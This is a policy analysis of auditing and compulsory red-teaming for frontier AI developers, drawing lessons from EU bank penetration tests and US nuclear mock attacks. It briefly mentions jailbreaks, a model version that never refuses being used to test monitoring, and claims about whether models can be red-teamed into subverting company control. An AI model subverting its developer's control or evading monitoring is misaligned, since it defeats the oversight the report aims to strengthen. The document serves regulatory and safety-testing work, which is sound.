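Two audits of the same developer can justify very different degrees of confidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make the difference clear:

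| Level | What the auditor does | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company and mainly assesses a particular system; the best of practice in January 2026 | Baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and assesses the company as a whole | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
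| AAL-3 | Takes still less on trust | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

An audit at the basic level would have helped little in some earlier scandals. For example, an auditor who relied on Celotex's account of its cladding test would not have known about the extra boards. METR had access to internal data and staff at Anthropic, so its work there goes some way towards AAL-2, although it covered one subject and not the whole company.

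At every level, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures, not just confirm the company's. This would fill one of the main gaps in Version 3. An auditor could notice that the developer in the January example had forgotten its business customers, and test that route without waiting for the developer to add it to the plan.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks discussion of auditing has moved faster than the science. Researchers have not settled on methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and companies seldom make structured safety claims that an auditor could prove or disprove. She argues that standards cannot develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgments, and that the evidence should be public. Heavy redaction therefore does harm beyond the report in question, because other researchers cannot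 learn from the missing evidence.

Apollo responds to the lack of standards by having developers make specific claims, which evaluators then try to verify or falsify. In its OpenAI pilot, one claim is that strong red-teaming does not get models to subvert the company's control. A biology claim might be that no tester with a life sciences degree can get a complete protocol from the model within 40 hours. An auditor could try to disprove this without first settling how to measure biological risk in general. But the developer would choose the claim, so a regulator would need the power to reject one that was too easy to meet.

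An audit with the wrong scope can be useless even if the auditor is independent and competent. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The Center thinks an effective assessment must consider the most consequential ways harm can arise and the harms that most affect people. Otherwise it may protect the companies more than the public. The Center's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* adds that evaluations often fail to measure what their designers intended and that experts disagree about which risks matter most.

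### Resident federal examiners

A government could also do the checking itself. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Frontier Scenario* illustrates its proposal with a fictional developer, Unicorn AI, where a team of 10 to 12 federal examiners works permanently. They read the company's test results, red-team reports and records of who raised which concerns, but they do not approve its research or products. Because they are there every day, they notice when a test that used to take six weeks suddenly takes two, and ask why.

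A separate federal team tests the model itself. Unicorn gives 45 days' notice before using a new model internally. The team then has 30 days to test a version without safeguards, using tests the company has never seen. Unicorn's own red team had judged the model to be just below a cyber threshold, but the federal testers, who have better tools, get it to perform above that threshold.

The lead examiner sends Unicorn a formal letter, and the company has seven days to propose a remedy. Unicorn also suspends internal use of the model because its own framework requires this once a model crosses the threshold. The regulator had already reviewed and approved that framework, so Unicorn cannot quietly rewrite it.

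This is fiction by an advocacy group, so the system's success in it is little evidence that it would work in practice. A real agency that was short of staff would have trouble with the 30-day limit, because Unicorn may proceed if the testers find nothing in that time. Resident examiners might also become too close to the people they supervise. Having a separate team of visiting testers should help, since they compare many companies and don't work inside any of them.

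Inspectors in US meat plants could only watch companies carry out their plans, but the examiners of AI developers would also have to be able to judge the plans. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes giving the testing agency special powers over hiring and pay, which the agency would probably need to compete with developers for staff.

### Are there enough auditors?

Few people can red-team a frontier model well, and an unqualified auditor may be worse than none if the public trusts the result. But there are also few developers, so few teams are needed. Unicorn is the twelfth company in its fictional scheme, so resident teams of 10 to 12 people at all twelve would need 120 to 144 people, plus the visiting testers. Resident teams for the five to eight companies that California's law probably covers would need 50 to 96. METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI have 12 people between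 them.

Developers, evaluators and governments also recruit from the same small group. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with more than a dozen contributors, calls on California to strengthen its capacity to evaluate AI. By the time Carnegie published it, one of its writers had joined Anthropic, one of its advisers had joined OpenAI, and another writer had joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports under SB 53.

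Brundage and colleagues suggest several ways to make better use of scarce expertise. Auditors could form consortia or subcontract the parts they cannot do, automate routine checks, and earn accreditation for particular specialties. A nonprofit body, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of US public companies, would supervise them and could revoke their accreditation. That body and the regulator would need experts of their own, but fewer than if they did every audit themselves.

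The shortage of auditors makes Gujarat's random assignment hard to copy. METR already works with Anthropic and OpenAI, and Apollo and Transluce work with OpenAI, so a random draw would often pick an organisation with existing ties to the company. A regulator could start by re-checking a sample of audits, which needs fewer people than replacing the whole system. It could also limit the first compulsory audits to the most capable models and a few severe risks. The shortage justifies starting small, but auditors learn much of the work by doing it, so it is a weak reason to have no audits at all.

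### Liability as a backstop

Courts can act even if no examiner or auditor had noticed a problem. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the *Los Angeles Times*. If the claim succeeds, other developers will have a stronger reason to look for similar weaknesses before their models cause harm.

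Companies may also have a reason not to look for weaknesses. A red-team report that describes a weakness is good evidence that the harm was foreseeable, so a cautious lawyer might advise a company to test less or write less down. Coglianese and Lazer's model predicts this behavior when a firm must act on the risks it finds but has no duty to look for them. Liability therefore works better alongside a rule like Version 3, which requires testing and record-keeping. A court could then count a missing test against the developer, so a company would gain nothing by avoiding tests.

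Liability is weakest as a deterrent against the largest harms. If a catastrophe cost society $1 trillion and the developer could pay only $100 billion, a lawsuit could make it pay for at most a tenth of the damage. Compulsory insurance would increase the amount available to victims and give insurers a financial reason to inspect a developer's testing before covering it.

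## How can the requirement be revised as capabilities change?

A red-teaming law may stay in force for years while models and attack methods change every few months. A legislature cannot rewrite the law each time, but it can let a regulator revise the details or make certain events trigger a new test. Two other industries already face compulsory adversarial testing. EU banks get new threat scenarios for each test, while US nuclear power plants must defend against the attacker set out in an official description, which the government revises occasionally.

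### New scenarios for every bank

In 2016 De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), the Dutch central bank, began TIBER, a programme in which financial institutions hire specialists to attack their live computer systems. Hielkema and Kleijmeer's *Lessons Learned and Evolving Practices of the TIBER Framework for Resilience Testing* (2019) explains that the programme was voluntary at first, and that DNB kept its supervisors out of the tests because immediate supervisory measures in response to findings might have made institutions less willing to run a daring test. The supervisors still saw a summary of the results and the repair plan.

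The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) made such tests compulsory for some firms from 2025. These firms must run one at least every three years, according to the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the process:

| Stage | Who acts | What the rules require |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Firm, with the authority's approval | Choose the critical functions to test, within six months of notice |
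| Threat analysis | Outside analysts | Study who might attack this firm and how, usually for about four weeks |
| Scenarios | Firm, with advice from the authority | Select at least three, of which one may involve a threat that does not yet exist |
| Attack | Testers | Attack live systems for at least 12 weeks without the defenders' knowledge |
| Review | Testers and defenders | Replay the attack together within ten weeks |
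| Repair | Firm | Explain the cause of each weakness and who will fix it, within eight weeks of the authority accepting the reports |

The simulated threat can change without an amendment to the regulation. A bank's testers might imitate a criminal gang in one test and, three years later, a state agency that uses AI agents to find flaws in the bank's software.

The analysts who describe the threat must work separately from the testers, even if one company employs both, because testers may favour attacks they have used before. If the testers cannot get past the first line of defence, the firm being tested can give them a "leg-up", such as access to its internal network, so that they have time to test the defences behind it. An AI red team that could not jailbreak a model in two weeks might similarly get a version that never refuses, to find out whether the developer's monitoring would catch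 the misuse.

The regulation sets no pass mark. A firm whose defences failed completely would have to plan repairs, but it could still receive the official attestation, which DNB describes as proof that the test met the quality requirements.

Evidence that these tests make banks safer is limited. Britain's similar scheme, CBEST, reached its tenth anniversary in 2024 (Bank of England, 2024). The Bank of England (2025) later warned that vulnerabilities recurred because quick repairs often left underlying problems, such as weak identity controls, in place. The tests evidently find real weaknesses, but this does not show how many attacks they have prevented.

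An AI regulator could copy the new scenarios but not the timetable. If a firm used all the time allowed and the attack lasted the minimum 12 weeks, a single test would take about 60 weeks, not counting the authority's approvals, and several generations of models could appear in that time.

### One official attacker for nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes the attackers that every nuclear plant must be able to repel, including their number, training, weapons and tactics. It calls this description the design basis threat and keeps the details secret. GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) reports that the NRC wrote the first version in the late 1970s and had revised it twice by 2006. The first revision added a vehicle bomb after two incidents in 1993, and the second added more attackers and weapons after the attacks of September 2001.

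NRC staff normally review the threat twice a year, but the revision after September 2001 took 19 months. Plants then had another 18 months to put new security plans into effect. Congress ordered another revision in 2005, which the NRC completed in April 2007, according to the Congressional Research Service (2012). Under the 2007 revision, plants had to expect several teams attacking from different directions.

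Before September 2001, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staged mock attacks at each nuclear plant about once every eight years. Since 2005, the law has required them at least every three years. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, which covers 2025, describes how they work. NRC inspectors study the plant and, with help from active-duty special operations troops, design scenarios that probe its weaknesses. A mock attacking force then tries to reach the plant's safety equipment and simulate destroying enough of it to damage the reactor. One team of guards takes part while the usual guards continue to protect the plant.

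If the defence fails, the plant must fix the weakness and, where necessary, put temporary protection in place first. The other official consequences are mild. All eight failed exercises from 2018 to 2025 led to findings of "very low" security significance, the lowest category.

By 1998, mock attackers had succeeded at 27 of the 57 nuclear plants tested, according to *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (Lyman, 2026). In 2025, they succeeded in 2 of 33 exercises. These figures are not directly comparable, because one counts plants and the other counts exercises, and the official attacker became stronger in between. But Lyman, who works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, agrees that security has improved significantly. The mock attacks probably helped by exposing weaknesses, but the September 11 attacks also led to stricter rules and more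 than $1.2 billion of spending on security by mid-2004.

### Guidance that a regulator can amend

A law can set a binding goal and leave the methods to official guidance, as building codes do with acceptable solutions. A regulator with enough expert staff could amend the guidance within weeks or months of learning about a new attack or a better test. Without that staff, the guidance would go out of date like any other protocol.

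TIBER changed quickly while it was still guidance. DNB and some of the institutions ran pilot tests in 2017, before the framework was final. The pilots showed that it was wasteful for each institution to pay for its own analysis of general threats to the sector, so the programme began to organise that analysis centrally.

Much of the guidance later became binding. DORA required the new rules to follow the TIBER framework, according to A&O Shearman's *European Commission adopts Delegated Regulation on RTS on threat-led penetration testing* (2025). In 2019, Hielkema and Kleijmeer had described a 12-week attack phase. Twelve weeks is now the legal minimum, and the EU would have to amend a regulation to shorten it.

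By then the authorities had nine years of experience, so making the method binding was probably reasonable. An AI regulator that made its first protocol binding after one year would have much less evidence that the protocol worked.

### The moving "state of the art"

If a requirement refers to the "state of the art", as Article 55 of the EU AI Act does, the standard can rise as researchers develop better methods, without any amendment to the law. A regulator or court decides afterwards whether a developer kept up.

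Suppose a developer finishes its tests in March, researchers publish a much stronger attack in April, and the developer releases its model in May. The phrase does not make clear whether the developer should have tested again. It also offers little protection if the whole field tests badly, because the best available test may then be a poor one. Secret methods are another problem, since a developer can hardly be at fault for not using a technique that only its competitor knows.

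A regulator could reduce the uncertainty by publishing a list of methods that are no longer good enough, with the date each stops counting toward compliance. Officials would find this easier than naming the best method, and the list would be useful even if incomplete.

### Standards written elsewhere

A law can also require developers to follow a standard that another body writes and revises. If the law names a particular edition, officials must adopt a new edition before it becomes binding. If the law refers to the latest edition, the standards body can change the legal duty on its own schedule, though a revision may take years. This also gives the companies on its committees more influence over the law.

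The Commission wrote TIBER's method into a regulation under DORA, but firms may follow the TIBER framework wherever the two are consistent. The ECB announced revised guidance in *TIBER-EU Framework updated to align with DORA* (2025), two days before the Commission adopted the regulation.

The nuclear industry has been closely involved in setting the standard for its own tests. In the NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), staff described plans to evaluate a scoring method the industry was developing, which would limit how many of the official attacker's capabilities a mock attack could combine. Staff said this would keep scenarios challenging but reasonable for a private security force, though they acknowledged it could give the impression that exercises no longer tested the full threat. An AI standard could have a similar effect if it let testers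 fine-tune a model or spread a request over many accounts, but not both.

Companies may also have influenced the official description of the attacker. GAO found that, before the 2003 revision, NRC staff dropped some weapons from their draft after the industry objected. Companies had argued that these weapons would be too expensive to defend against, or that defending against them was the government's job. NRC officials said the changes came from further analysis of the intelligence and of what defences were reasonable. The commissioners, who had no explicit criteria for what a private security force could reasonably resist, then left out two more weapons that their staff thought terrorists could plausibly use.

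GAO recommended that the commissioners adopt such criteria and that a separate office consult the industry. An AI regulator could have one team assess what attackers can do and another decide how much of that a developer must withstand.

### Events that trigger a new test

A law can require a new test after a gain in capability, a new use or an incident. The developer usually has to notice the event and act on it. Automated tests might take hours or days, and a full red-team exercise might take several weeks.

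The main difficulty is defining the event. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, point out that drug regulators have a clearly identifiable product to regulate, usually a molecule, whereas in frontier AI the product is hard to define. A drug's molecule stays the same after approval, but a developer can retrain a model, give it new tools or relax its filters without changing its name.

Measurable triggers would leave less room for argument about when to retest. For example, a developer might have to retest whenever a change to its biology filter cut the number of blocked requests by more than 10 per cent. The 85 per cent cut for Claude Fable 5 would have triggered a retest. But a developer could make nine successive cuts of 9 per cent, reducing the number of blocked requests by 57 per cent in total, without triggering one. The threshold should therefore apply to the total change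 since the last full test.

Gains in capability are harder to catch because a developer must look for them. It could run cheap automated tests every week and have the red team retest the model when scores rose sharply. The law would also need to specify whether customers could keep using the changed model during the retest.

### Results that expire

If test results have an expiry date, models must be retested even when nobody has noticed a change. The three-year testing cycles for banks and nuclear plants in effect set such a date, but three years would be far too long for frontier AI. At the slower of AISI's two estimates, the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete would grow by about 70 per cent in six months and about 23-fold in three years.

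A safeguard test gradually becomes less reliable after a model goes on sale, because attackers share new jailbreaks and can use newer models to look for more. This happens even though newer models do not make the older one more capable.

Regulators can also set the rule itself to expire. An annex of attack methods might lapse after 18 months unless the regulator renewed it, so anyone who wanted to keep an old test would have to justify it. A busy regulator might still renew the annex without reviewing it, or miss the deadline and leave developers with no protocol.

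Government delays can also disrupt a fixed schedule. A federal shutdown and an unplanned outage at one nuclear plant pushed its 2025 inspection into 2026. If an AI developer needed a new government test to keep its product on sale, a similar delay would penalise it for something it did not cause. The law could keep the old result valid for a short, fixed period when this happens.

### Learning from incidents

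Incident reports can show what the next tests should cover. After a developer reports an incident, the regulator works out what went wrong, and other developers check whether the same thing could happen with their models. California gives developers 15 days to report most critical incidents, but turning a report into a good test may take much longer, as the slow revisions of the nuclear design basis threat suggest.

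In the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, Scott Singer and colleagues describe California's law as a way to gather evidence for later policies. They say the state still has to decide, among other things, how to triage information about incidents. Drug regulators already have strong powers to act on evidence that arrives after approval. According to Carpenter and Ezell, they can order further trials, require label changes or remove a drug from the market.

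Companies may be reluctant to report their failures. TIBER's organisers addressed this by holding small, confidential meetings where experts decided on the spot what to share. Hielkema and Kleijmeer report that this worked well, but outside researchers could not learn from those discussions. An AI regulator could turn an incident into a test and give it to every developer without naming the company involved.

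A rule revised only in response to incidents will be too late for the first disaster of a new kind. The NRC added vehicle bombs to its official description of the threat only after the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center and a vehicle intrusion at a nuclear plant. TIBER's "Scenario X" is meant to anticipate new threats by letting testers use techniques that nobody has yet seen but experts expect.

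### The costs of adaptability

Revising requirements makes it harder for developers to plan. A developer that begins testing in January needs to know what the regulator will expect in March. The regulator could apply the guidance in force when testing began, unless it finds an urgent danger.

Consulting companies before a change can help too. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) studied seven US systems for enforcing security standards and concluded that involving the affected parties helps avoid unnecessary burdens and makes compliance more likely. But a regulator should publish what it changed after consultation and why, or outsiders cannot tell whether it corrected a mistake or gave in to pressure.

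A flexible programme is also easier to weaken. The NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) records the commissioners' decision in April to give plants a larger part in writing the scenarios and to treat exercises as a way to learn and correct weaknesses. After 2028, the NRC will only observe one exercise that the plant conducts. Its staff had recommended two exercises per inspection, as Nuclear News notes in *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026).

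Lyman says the industry had asked for self-run exercises before the 2001 attacks. The official who then led the mock attacks called that proposal "meaningless NRC rubber-stamping of whatever the industry decided it could afford". The NRC says the new approach to scenarios makes better use of resources and that the agency still reviews and approves the scenarios.

A regulator can drop the pass mark without giving up control of the test. The NRC's staff argued reasonably against pass-or-fail labels, saying they had encouraged a "win or lose" mindset and disputes over scenarios. The EU's bank tests also have no pass mark, but the authority still approves the scope, the threat report and the attack plan, and firms must use outside testers for at least one in every three tests.

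The testers of banks also have a conflict of interest, because the firms they test choose and pay them, as the polluting plants in Gujarat chose and paid their auditors. The authority can reject testers who lack the required experience, but it does not assign testers to firms.

Frequent changes also make it harder to measure progress. If a bank resists one attack and fails against a different one three years later, its defences may have weakened or the second attack may have been harder. An AI regulator could keep a small set of attacks the same and use it only for comparison, while changing the rest of the test. It would have to keep that set secret, or developers would train their models to resist those attacks.

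### Changes to the example clauses

Each device would change or add to a particular sentence in the three example clauses. The numbers are again invented.

| Device | Sentence it would change | New or additional wording |
|---|---|---|
| Goal with guidance | Version 1, on following the annex | "The testers must use the methods a capable attacker would use. Following the regulator's current protocol counts as doing so." |
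| State of the art | Version 3(b), on the testing programme | "The programme may not rely on any method that the regulator had listed as outdated when testing began." |
| Outside standard | Version 3(c), on records | "Records must follow the latest edition of the reporting standard that the regulator has approved." |
| New scenarios | Version 3(a), on the threat analysis | "For each test, an outside analyst who is independent of the testers must propose new scenarios, including one based on an attack not yet seen." |
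| Trigger | Version 3(d), on material changes | "A change is material if it adds a tool, opens the model to a new type of customer, or cuts the requests a filter blocks by more than 10 per cent since the last full test." |
| Expiry | Version 2, on passing before release | "A pass is valid for six months." |
| Incident reports | Version 3(d), on revising the programme | "Within 30 days of a regulator's notice about an incident at any developer, the developer must test its own models for the same weakness." |

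If the developer in the January example had started selling to business customers after its first test, the trigger would have required a new test.

Version 2 only controls the release of a model, so a pass could expire without any consequence for a model already on sale. For the expiry date to affect those models, the clause would also have to cover continuing to offer them.

The new sentences would also require different amounts of work from the regulator. Developers would do most of the work after a trigger or an incident notice. But to keep the protocol and the list of outdated methods current, the regulator would need its own experts who followed the research closely enough to know when a method had stopped working.
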